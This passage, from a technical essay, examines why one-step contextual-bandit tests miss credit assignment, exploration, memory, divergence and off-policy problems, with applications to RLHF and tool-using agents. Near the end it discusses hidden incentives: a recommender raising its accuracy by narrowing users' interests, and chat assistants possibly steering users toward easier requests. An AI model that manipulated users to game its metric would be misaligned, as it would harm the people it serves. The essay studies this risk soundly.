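In Umbrella Length, the agent sees a forecast of rain or sunshine and decides whether to take an umbrella. Nothing it does afterwards matters, and it sees random, unrelated information for the rest of the episode. *Policy Gradients Incorporating the Future* (2021) says the agent receives a reward of +1 at the end if its first decision suited the forecast. Episodes last from 1 to 100 steps, and the agent plays 1,000 episodes at each length.

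The delay causes different problems for different learning rules. REINFORCE gives every action in an episode the same advantage, so in a 100-step episode where only the first action matters, the other 99 add noise to the weights that also control the first decision. A method that bootstraps instead passes information about the reward back through its own estimates. In the simplest version, which keeps a table of values and updates each state once as the agent passes through it, the first reward changes only the estimate for the last step. Each later episode carries the change back one more step, so the first decision is unaffected for about 100 episodes. DQN stores old transitions and trains on them repeatedly, which can speed this up.

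*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures this difficulty by "credit assignment length", the number of steps it takes for the best action to earn more total reward than the others. In a contextual bandit, this length is always 1. In the two-step example from the first section, it is 2, because action 1 in A has the higher total after one step (0.7 against 0.4), but action 2 has the higher total after two (1.3 against 0.7). In Umbrella Length, it is the length of the whole episode.

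In 2019, Osband and colleagues found that DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, a variant built for exploration, did quite well overall on the suite's credit assignment tasks. An actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, usually did worse. In 2021, a recurrent version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, scored only 0.33 on Umbrella Length, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Newer architectures haven't obviously helped. Ni and colleagues gave agents Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and found no improvement in long-term credit assignment.

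Agents built from language models face the same problem in less artificial tasks. In one example from *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), the agent's actions early in a conversation change the files it has to work with later, so a simple action may matter several requests later. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) describes tasks in which success depends on a chain of five to eight steps, but the observable credit goes to the last one, when the agent writes its result. An agent that learned only from that last step would get no direct credit for the steps that led to it.

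### Deep exploration

Deep Sea is a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each of N steps it moves down one row and either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves to the left carry none. The agent receives an extra reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step, which brings its total to 0.99. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

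An agent that acts at random makes N moves to the right in a row with probability 2⁻ᴺ. This is 1 in 1,024 for N = 10 and about 1 in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. The experiment allows 10,000 episodes, so a random agent will find the reward about ten times on average at N = 10 and will almost certainly never find it at N = 50.

Learning can make the reward harder to find. At first, the agent receives only small penalties for moving right, so it learns to move left. Suppose DQN has learned to choose left everywhere and still acts at random 5% of the time. It then moves right with probability 0.025 at each step, and the chance of ten such moves in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁶. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a run that fits this account. At N = 10, neither DQN nor A2C, an actor-critic method, found the reward in 10,000 episodes. A2C's total reward was −9.1. Since the penalty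 for each move right is 0.001 at this size, A2C must have moved right in only about 9% of its steps. Bootstrapped DQN found the reward in all but 169 episodes.

An agent in a contextual bandit also has to explore, but it learns something about an unfamiliar action's reward as soon as it tries the action. In Deep Sea, the agent learns from its first nine moves to the right only that each one carries a small penalty. It has to keep going anyway, which researchers call deep exploration. Bootstrapped DQN does this by training several networks on different random samples of its data. Each network also includes a fixed random function, which makes the networks' value estimates differ for squares the agent has rarely visited. The agent follows one network for a whole episode, so if that network overestimates the value of the far right of the grid, the agent goes all the way there.

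In the 2019 results, only Bootstrapped DQN performed well as the grid grew to N = 50, and it needed at least ten networks to solve the large grids reliably. Later agents do much better. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) reports an agent that learned grids of up to 120 × 120. DP-DQN, from *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, needs only one network and solved N = 50 in an average of about 1,925 episodes. At N = 20, it took 602 episodes, compared with 5,210 for Bootstrapped DQN. Ordinary DQN failed at that size with all ten random seeds.

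DP-DQN mixes invented transitions into its training data. These transitions start and end in random squares and have random rewards between 0 and 1, so squares the agent has never visited look promising. Without them, the agent failed with all ten seeds at N = 20. The method is easy to apply in a grid, where the programmer can list every state, but it's less clear what to invent when the states are camera images.

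*Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) illustrates what a bandit leaves untested even when the test is about exploration. Osband's agent usually follows its current policy. It tries another action only if the expected improvement, multiplied by how unlikely the current policy is to take that action, exceeds a fixed threshold. In a simple bandit, he can calculate the expected improvement exactly. In Deep Sea, an exact calculation would have to carry the agent's uncertainty through the Bellman equation, which he considers intractable for any nontrivial MDP, so he uses an approximation and adds a learned model of the environment and a planning step. The threshold he had chosen for bandits worked in Deep Sea without retuning, so the bandit tests were useful, but they could not have shown whether the approximation, the model or the planner worked.

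### Memory

In a contextual bandit, the context contains everything the agent needs for its choice. In Memory Length, the agent sees a cue of +1 or −1 at the first step and sees only the time after that. At the last step it must choose the action that matches the cue, and it earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. With one step, this is a contextual bandit with two contexts. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, which have no memory, learned nothing when the task had more than one step.

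The 2019 recurrent agent did well in episodes of up to about 30 steps, but in longer ones its performance fell abruptly to chance. Osband and colleagues had trained the network by sending feedback back through 30 steps, which explains the cutoff. In longer episodes, feedback from the last step did not reach the first, so the network did not learn to store the cue. A bandit test could not have revealed this limit because each of its episodes lasts only one step.

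Newer architectures have largely solved this task. In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) replaced the recurrent part of bsuite's agent with a Transformer or with S5, a faster design for long sequences. Both achieved a perfect median score. On a similar task, Ni and colleagues' Transformer agents remembered a cue for 1,500 steps, but they did no better at long-term credit assignment, which is therefore a separate ability from memory. Two bsuite tasks test these abilities separately. Memory Length requires the agent to remember the cue for the whole episode, but only the last action matters and its reward is immediate. Umbrella Length requires long credit assignment but no long-term memory.

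*ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) reports perfect success in corridors of up to a million steps, but its agent learned by imitating demonstrations, so the result concerns memory, not learning from rewards. Remembering one cue is also a narrow skill. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a chain of corridors with a new cue at the start of each, so the agent has to keep replacing the old cue.

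### An agent's own behaviour determines its data

When a bandit agent mislabels an image, the next image still comes from the same distribution, so an agent that is right 99% of the time gets 99% of the possible reward. In Deep Sea with N = 50, an agent that moves right 99% of the time reaches the reward in only about 61% of episodes (0.99⁵⁰), because a single wrong move puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the episode.

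The agent's behaviour also determines what data it can learn from. Before a DP-DQN agent finds the reward in Deep Sea, it collects thousands of transitions that earn nothing. If it gave each of them full weight, they would soon outweigh the invented transitions that make it explore, and it would become confident about a grid it had hardly seen. DP-DQN avoids this by weighting each transition it collects by how much the outcome differed from the network's prediction.

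A weak agent may not produce enough useful data to compare rules for credit assignment. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, a four-billion-parameter model completed the necessary chain of steps in only 24% of its attempts, and different ways of distributing credit made no difference. The paper attributes this to having too few completed chains to credit. Comparing these rules therefore requires an agent that already completes the chain fairly often, and passing a one-step test does not show that an agent will do so.

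### How bootstrapping can diverge

DQN trains its network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). It leaves out the second term when an episode ends, so in a one-step task the target is always r. A programmer could get the second term completely wrong, and the agent would still learn the MNIST bandit.

Learning can also fail when the second term is correct. Suppose a network with a single weight w estimates the value of one state as w and of another as 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and there are no rewards, so w should be 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

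w ← w + 0.1 (1.8w − w) = 1.08w.

Each update moves the estimate toward its target, but the target moves further away because it depends on the same weight, w. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates.

Updates of the second state would normally correct this. Their target is 0, and each one multiplies w by 0.6, so one update of each state multiplies w by about 0.65, and w shrinks toward 0. The correction fails when the agent updates the first state much more often than the second. This can happen with off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about. If the other policy nearly always takes some other action in the second state, its data contain few of the transitions that would reduce w.

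The divergence thus needs bootstrapping, off-policy data and estimates that share weights. A contextual bandit can have the last two, but its target is an observed reward that doesn't depend on w, so an update such as w ← w + 0.1 (r − w) moves w a tenth of the way toward the reward every time. A bandit agent can still diverge if its step size is too large, but not because its targets depend on its own estimates. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which slows the feedback from estimates to targets but doesn't eliminate it.

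A milder problem is overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger of the two estimates is then 0.5 on average. In a one-step task, this error may lead the agent to choose a poor action, but the reward then corrects the estimate. In a longer task, the agent also uses the inflated value as a target when it updates its estimates for earlier states, so the error can spread. Osband and colleagues suspected overestimation when Bootstrapped DQN, even with many networks, failed some versions of a task in which the agent must swing up a pole.

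### Evaluating a policy from another policy's data

Sometimes an experimenter wants to know how a new policy would do but has data only from an old one. The usual correction, called importance weighting, multiplies the reward of each recorded episode by

π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_H | s_H)/μ(a_H | s_H),

where π is the new policy and μ the old one. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often thus count for more, and the average is correct. With H = 1 there is only one ratio.

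Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one is deterministic. Each ratio is then 2 if the recorded action matches the new policy's choice and 0 if it doesn't. A one-step episode has a weight of 2 or 0. An episode of 20 steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, if all 20 actions match, and 0 otherwise. In a million recorded episodes, the experimenter can expect about one full match, and the whole estimate would depend on it.

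The number of episodes needed grows just as fast. If every episode earns a total reward of 1, the weighted reward has a variance of 2ᴴ − 1. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes that would reduce the standard error of the estimate to 0.01.

| Steps per episode | Weight if every action agrees | Share of episodes that agree | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 10,000 |
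| 5 | 32 | 1 in 32 | 310,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | about 10 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 10 billion |

The growth is slower when the two policies are similar. If the old policy took the new policy's action 90% of the time, the largest weight after 20 steps would be only about 8. Other methods replace some of the weights with estimated values, at the risk of bias. Still, an evaluation method that works well on a bandit may be useless for episodes of 20 steps, and testing it on the bandit would not reveal this.

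### What defenders of one-step tests concede

Defenders of one-step tests accept these limits because they claim only that passing is necessary, not sufficient. Osband and colleagues call the bandit and MNIST experiments "basic" because they don't target any particular core issue in reinforcement learning.

The 2019 results support both sides. DQN did well on the basic tasks and extremely poorly on exploration and memory, so its basic scores would have predicted the rest poorly. But those scores also make its failure in Deep Sea easier to interpret, because they make a general fault in the network or training code less likely. The recurrent agent usually did worse than DQN on everything except memory, so doing well on a sequential task doesn't guarantee good results on the basic ones.

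Using a one-step test alone is harder to defend when the agent is meant for longer tasks. The bandit's short running time is a weak justification, because Umbrella Length, Deep Sea and Memory Length come in the same software and also run quickly.

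## The case that some real systems already face a one-step problem

Some systems face a contextual bandit problem in actual use. A system whose decisions each bring one reward and don't affect the next context never needs the abilities that a one-step test doesn't measure.

Microsoft's customer support bot is a deployed example. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) describe how it learned to respond to a customer's question. The context is the question, details such as the customer's operating system, and a short list of possible solutions. The bot can start a solution, ask a yes/no question, offer a choice of topics or give up. The main reward is the customer's answer when the bot later asks whether its solution helped. A long conversation may separate the decision from that answer, but Karampatziakis and colleagues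 credit the reward to the one decision and treat everything else the bot does as part of the environment.

This works as long as the rest of the bot stays the same. The delay itself is harmless, because only one learned decision could have earned the reward. If a second part of the bot were also learning, the reward for the first decision would depend on how well the second part currently behaved. In the two-step example, the value of going to B depended on the agent's behaviour there in the same way. Karampatziakis and colleagues planned to move to short episodes, and said that proper credit assignment would then be important.

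### A whole response as one action

The largest example today is the training of language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After it has learned from a large body of text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score responses. A policy gradient method then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead and give a reward of 1 or 0.

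Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the ways RLHF differs from standard reinforcement learning. The prompts come from a dataset, the response doesn't determine the next prompt, and one score covers the whole response. This is a contextual bandit in which the prompt x is the context, the response y is the action and r(x, y) is the reward. According to a statistical survey of the same title by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), many RLHF methods make this simplification. Researchers used the idea before chatbots. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, points out that they had trained translation systems on user feedback by treating each translated sentence as one action, and he sees no marked difference between their algorithm and RLHF.

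If each response counts as one action, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible actions of 100 tokens, compared with ten in the MNIST bandit. An untrained agent would never find a good one by chance. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the number of actions matters much less for a language model, because it starts from a strong policy and the prompt narrows the choice further. In its experiments, plain REINFORCE did better than PPO, then the most common method for RLHF. The measure was how often another language model preferred the responses, so the result may not match people's preferences.

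Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting version, π_ref. They subtract β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. On average, this is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

### Why both framings give the same gradient

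The same training can also be described as an MDP in which every token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the transition function adds the new token to the end. The horizon is the length of the response, which may be thousands of tokens. All rewards are zero until the last token.

For plain REINFORCE, it makes no difference which description one uses. The model's probability of writing a response of T tokens is the product of its probabilities for each token,

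π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁),

so the logarithm is a sum:

ln π(y | x) = Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

In the bandit framing, REINFORCE changes each weight w by α (r − b) ∂ ln π(y | x)/∂w. Substituting the sum gives

Δw = α Σₜ (r − b) ∂ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)/∂w.

In the token-level framing, REINFORCE multiplies each token's term by the total reward that comes after it, minus a baseline b. Because the only reward, r, comes at the end, this factor is r − b for every token when there is no discounting. If both versions use the same baseline, their updates are identical for every sampled response, not just on average.

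Discounting would break the equality. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token response would receive about 0.00004 of the final reward. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set γ to 1, since the score is for the whole response and there is no good reason to give its early tokens less credit.

The equality is an instance of Williams's unfolded network, in which an episode becomes one pass through a larger network. The model writes tokens one after another, but nothing outside it responds between tokens, so working out which token led to the reward is structural credit assignment in Tavakoli's sense.

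### What the choice of framing changes

The framings lead to different algorithms once a method does more than plain REINFORCE. The biggest difference is that a token-level method can give each token its own advantage.

Suppose a model answers a question in two tokens. The first token chooses between two approaches, each with probability 0.5. The second gives the answer, which is right 80% of the time after the good approach and 20% of the time after the bad one. In one sample, the model chooses the bad approach but gets the right answer and earns a reward of 1. A response-level method subtracts the average reward, 0.5, and gives both tokens an advantage of +0.5. A token-level method can instead set each token's advantage to the change that token made in the expected reward. The first token lowered it from 0.5 to 0.2, an advantage of −0.3. The second raised it from 0.2 to 1, an advantage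 of +0.8.

Over many samples, the response-level method also gives the bad approach an average advantage of −0.3 (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5). The token-level method reaches this average with less noise if it knows the expected reward at each point. PPO has to estimate that reward with a value network, usually another copy of the language model. This network takes a lot of memory, and errors in its estimates can cause bad policy updates.

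PPO, as developers use it for RLHF, mixes the one-step and token-by-token framings. The reward model scores the whole response, and PPO assigns this score to the last token, but PPO also estimates a value for every token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this "an interesting contradiction".

Clipping is another difference. Developers often make several updates with the same batch of responses, and the model changes with each one. PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio has risen above a limit such as 1.2, PPO stops raising its probability. A similar lower limit applies to tokens with negative advantages. On the first update all ratios are 1, so clipping has no effect.

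The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, no token reaches the limit, but the response becomes about 7.3 times as likely. A limit of 1.2 on whole responses would have stopped the updates long before that. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), one of the methods in Lambert's book, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in this example. It clips or keeps the response as a whole because the reward also applies to the whole response. If one token's ratio rises to 1.5 and the other 199 don't change, PPO clips that token, but GSPO's ratio is only about 1.002, so it doesn't clip the response.

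Developers must also decide how to average over tokens. The derivation above adds up the tokens' terms, but some common implementations then divide the sum by the length of the response. If a wrong response of 100 tokens and a wrong response of 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short one and −0.001 in the long one. This weaker correction per token for long wrong answers may encourage the model to ramble. Dividing every response's sum by the same constant avoids this, since it has the same effect as a smaller step size. Neither framing justifies dividing by each response's own length, so this is an implementation choice, though it is easily mistaken for a property of the algorithm.

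Methods can also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from each token's reward, so a token's advantage reflects the penalties from that token onward. A response-level method can subtract the sum of the penalties from the final reward, so every token's advantage reflects all of them. Both are correct on average, because a token can't affect the penalties on earlier tokens, but the response-level version is noisier.

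### RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) do not use a value network. For each prompt, they sample several responses and score each one relative to the others. Every token in a response then receives the same advantage.

With K responses to a prompt, RLOO uses the average reward of the other K − 1 responses as the baseline:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1).

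A response doesn't affect its own baseline, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses this method and explicitly treats the language model as a contextual bandit.

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

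It also uses PPO's clipping, and usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term. Lambert shows that including the response in its own average only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor, (K − 1)/K. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it varies from prompt to prompt. With four responses and rewards of 1 or 0, the advantages are as follows.

| Right answers among four | RLOO, right | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong |
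|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.33 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the first three rows, GRPO's advantages are larger than RLOO's by a constant factor, which is 1.5 when half the answers are right and about 1.73 when only one is right or only one is wrong. GRPO thus gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The effect is stronger with larger groups. Some researchers remove the division for this reason, but Lambert notes that a single right answer to a very hard question may be worth the extra weight.

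Both methods depend on trying several actions in the same context, which an ordinary bandit doesn't allow. A website can't show one visitor four different advertisements at the same moment and compare the results, but someone training a language model can submit the same prompt again. The feedback is still partial, because four responses are a tiny share of those possible, but the comparison between them is much cleaner than a website could get.

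### Whether token-level credit helps

Several studies argue that the bandit framing throws away useful detail. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an interesting case, because it began as a bandit method and Rafailov and colleagues later reinterpreted it at the level of tokens. DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Its derivation starts from the best possible policy under the KL penalty, which has the form

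π⋆(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

Rafailov and colleagues derive the same training rule from the token-level MDP. They show that, for the best policy, a token's β ln(π⋆/π_ref) equals its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the value of the text so far. When the only reward comes at the end, this is much like the token-level advantage in the two-token example, so the bad approach would get a negative number even in a response that ended well.

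Comparisons between whole responses can provide information about single tokens because many responses share a beginning. If most responses that start with the bad approach lose their comparisons, the model has to lower the probability of that beginning. The result describes the best policy, though, and a model trained on limited data only approximates that policy.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies this in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization, which first trains a model with DPO, then uses that model's token-level scores as rewards for PPO. The method scored 7.5 points higher than ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat models, and it matched PPO with an eighth of the data. This is good evidence that training PPO with one reward on the last token is inefficient. But the token-level rewards came from people's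 choices between whole responses, so the method made better use of response-level feedback without needing any feedback on individual tokens.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide up the reward in another way. Their reward model is a Transformer, which gives each token an attention weight when it computes a score. They distribute the score over the tokens in proportion to these weights, and report faster and more stable training. Because the weights add up to 1, the total reward for each response can stay the same. The best response to each prompt then stays the same too, and only the information available during learning changes.

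*Back to Basics* improved on PPO by dropping the value network and treating the response as one action. This doesn't conflict with the previous result, which came from better token-level rewards, because both methods beat a version of PPO that places a response-level reward on the last token. Comparing the two methods with each other on the same data would be more informative than comparing either with PPO.

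The task itself is still not sequential in the way that Deep Sea is, because the model can't learn anything about the outside world halfway through a response, and its response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. For single responses, the bandit accurately describes the environment, and the token-level framing provides better ways to distribute credit within an action.

Assigning credit among the tokens within that one action can still be hard. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives response lengths from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems to over 30,000 for difficult ones. Zhang calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses.

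### Agents that use tools

The bandit framing fails when a language model works as an agent. A coding agent might run a program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again. The error message is new input that depends on what the agent did earlier, so the agent's actions influence its later contexts.

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes this kind of task formally. At each turn, the model writes reasoning and takes an action, and the environment returns an observation. After the last turn, the model gives an answer and receives a single reward of 1 or 0. Developers often train such agents with GRPO, as *Self-Credit* does, and give every token the model wrote the same advantage.

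The bandit-style update is still correct on average, even though a bandit no longer correctly describes the task. The probability of an episode is now the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the model's weights, so they disappear from the gradient, as they do in Lambert's general derivation. The only change needed is to leave text the model didn't write out of the sum over tokens.

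Giving a whole attempt a single reward weakens the learning signal. In one software engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes a bad tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information, describes response-level credit as simple and robust but sometimes slow to reach important early steps. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which studies command-line agents, points out that comparing whole attempts doesn't identify the step that changed the outcome.

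With an agent, it is also harder to find out whether a particular step mattered. For a single response, a trainer can keep the first 50 tokens, have the model write the rest several times, and see how often it succeeds. For an agent, the trainer must also restore the files, web pages and anything else the agent may have changed, because the same text can go with different states of the world.

Zhang shows how badly records of past episodes can mislead. Suppose an agent's records show that it used each of two tools half the time and always succeeded. A condition missing from the records determined which tool it used. In one possible world, tool 1 always works and tool 2 works only under the condition in which the agent used it. In another, the roles are reversed. Tool 1's success rate is 0.5 higher than tool 2's in the first world and 0.5 lower in the second, but the records are the same in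 both, so no analysis of them can show which tool is better. A bandit agent avoids this problem by choosing at random with known probabilities that depend only on the context it sees.

Researchers have responded with many new methods. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, counts 56 whose main contribution is a new way to assign credit in language-model training, and 31 of these deal at least partly with agents. Some reward individual turns. MT-GRPO combines feedback on a turn, such as the quality of a search, with the final result. GiGPO looks for states that several attempts share and compares the actions taken there. In effect, it finds small bandits inside the longer task, but it needs the same state to recur. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to turns without repeated states, a separate value network or extra continuations.

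RLHF could leave out discounting, a standard element of reinforcement learning. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for agents, because their tool calls are distinct decisions with different long-term consequences.

### A bandit at each step of an agent

*OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a contextual bandit inside a multi-step agent. The language model stays fixed, while a small bandit algorithm chooses which tool the agent uses at each step and learns as the agent works through a stream of tasks.

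The context is a list of numbers, u, from the model's last layer just before it would name a tool. These numbers summarize the task and everything that has happened so far. For each tool a, the algorithm keeps a weight vector θₐ and a matrix Aₐ that records the contexts in which it has tried the tool. It chooses the tool with the highest value of

θₐ · u + α √(uᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ u).

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the tool in similar contexts. The constant α sets how much the agent explores. After each choice, the algorithm updates only the chosen tool. The initial weights come from the language model's representation of the tool's name.

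Yu and colleagues tested this with two small language models on four sets of tool-use tasks. They scored each agent by F1, which combines the share of its chosen tools that were right with the share of the right tools that it chose. In all eight combinations of model and task set, the bandit scored 0.016 to 0.094 higher than ReAct, a standard way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. It also beat CLIN, which keeps written notes on past tasks, in seven of the eight.

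This success depends on the reward. Each task comes with a list of the right tools, and the agent earns 1 whenever it chooses a tool that is still on the list. Whoever wrote the list has already done the temporal credit assignment. The order of the tools doesn't matter, so a right choice now doesn't prevent another later, and a myopic agent loses nothing by ignoring future rewards. In a separate test on artificial data, Yu and colleagues compared this reward with a single reward at the end. With the single reward, F1 fell from 0.536 to 0.323, and the share of best choices fell from 98.0% to 36.2%.

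Yu and colleagues state that each action changes the contexts that follow, and they don't claim that the whole language model is a bandit. Their results show that a bandit can be a useful part of a sequential agent if something else supplies a good reward for each step. A deployed assistant would rarely have a list of the right tools. If it had to learn from whether the customer's problem was eventually solved, it would face much the same difficulty as the support bot with several learned decisions.

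### Systems that change their own future contexts

A system may also influence its contexts over weeks or months, long after a single task has ended, as with the Bing advertisements that lead users to ignore advertisements. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the incentives this can create for a system. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own predictions or behaviour.

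Their example is a recommendation system whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better by learning more about its users, as the developers intend, but also if its users become easier to predict. Suppose it correctly predicts 90% of clicks by users with narrow interests and 60% of clicks by users with broad interests. If half of its users have narrow interests, its accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations raise that share to 80%, by narrowing people's interests or driving others away, its accuracy rises to 84%, although it hasn't become better at predicting either group.

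An ordinary bandit learner receives no credit for this second route, because its update for each recommendation uses only the reward for that recommendation and ignores any effect on later users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner doesn't respond to it, and they want this one to stay hidden. On their view, ignoring the long-term effects of actions is an advantage of the one-step framing, since a method that handled delayed consequences better might learn to change its users.

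The one-step learner can still change its users by accident, and a change in how developers train it can reveal an incentive to change them. Suppose a company runs ten such recommenders for separate groups of users, and every month replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Each recommender still learns from one click at a time, but the monthly selection rewards any recommender whose users have become easier to predict, so the whole process now favours changing the users. A standard bandit test would not detect this, because it draws every context independently of the agent's past actions.

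Chat assistants are in a similar position. During RLHF, the model's response doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. In use, the next message comes from a person who has just read the response. A clarifying question may get a low score but lead to a much better answer one message later. Training on whole conversations could reward the model for asking that question, but it could also reward the model for steering the user toward requests that are easier to satisfy.

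## Does a one-step test isolate action selection?

Researchers often use contextual bandits to isolate action selection, meaning how an agent learns to choose among the available actions, because these tasks have no delayed rewards. The delay is absent only if each episode ends after one action and the agent's learning rule treats that as the end. Even then, several other difficulties remain, and any of them can produce the same bad learning curve.

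### Independent contexts in one long episode

Experimenters sometimes run a bandit as a long episode. The environment draws a new context after every action, independently of the past, and stops after perhaps 100 actions. The agent's actions don't affect the contexts, so the task is still a bandit. But an agent built for MDPs doesn't have this information in advance, so it estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards, as it would in any other task.

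The Bellman equation shows what it has to learn. Write V̄ for the value of the best action, averaged over contexts. In an endless chain, the next context doesn't depend on the action, so

Q⋆(x, a) = r(x, a) + γV̄.

Choosing the best action in every context and averaging gives V̄ = E[max r] + γV̄, where E[max r] is the average best reward. Solving for V̄ and substituting gives

Q⋆(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ E[max r] / (1 − γ).

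In the example with contexts A and B, the average best reward is 0.8. With γ = 0.9, every action value therefore increases by 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 7.2.

| Context and action | One-step value | Value in the chain, γ = 0.9 | Value in the chain, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 79.9 |
| A, action 2 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 79.6 |
| B, action 1 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 79.4 |
| B, action 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 80.1 |

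The best actions and the gaps of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B are the same in every column. But the agent now has to estimate a large constant that doesn't affect its choice. An error of 4% in one value is enough to reverse the order of the actions in A when γ = 0.9, and this falls to 0.4% when γ = 0.99.

The problem also arises in continuing tasks. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows that discounted values in these tasks generally contain a constant equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ. The constant doesn't affect which action is chosen, but errors in estimating it can hide the differences in value that do. The paper also points out that the agent has to learn the constant separately for each action.

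The constant that future rewards add to every action's value can make a wrong early preference much harder to correct. Suppose an agent's value table starts at zero, and it has so far learned values only for action 2 in A and the right action in B. With a step size of 0.1 and the other estimates settled, the agent needs 9 tries of action 1 in A before that action's estimate overtakes action 2's if episodes last one step. In an endless chain it needs 30 tries with γ = 0.9 and 52 with γ = 0.99, because action 2's estimate already includes the constant and action 1's starts from zero. An experimenter could easily mistake the delay for poor exploration.

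Naik and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. Five standard algorithms, including DQN and PPO, did poorly when the discount factor was large or when the same constant was added to every reward. Subtracting the estimated average helped, though performance still fell somewhat as the discount factor approached 1. Actions in these tasks have long-term consequences, so the results don't show how much the constant would matter in a chained bandit.

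A simpler remedy in a bandit is to end the episode after each action or set γ to 0. An experimenter who ends the episode still has to check how the software labels the ending. Many agents continue to bootstrap when an episode stops because of a time limit, since the task has not finished. If the code labels the end of a one-step episode as a time limit, the agent may keep adding an estimate of future reward.

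### Later rewards as noise

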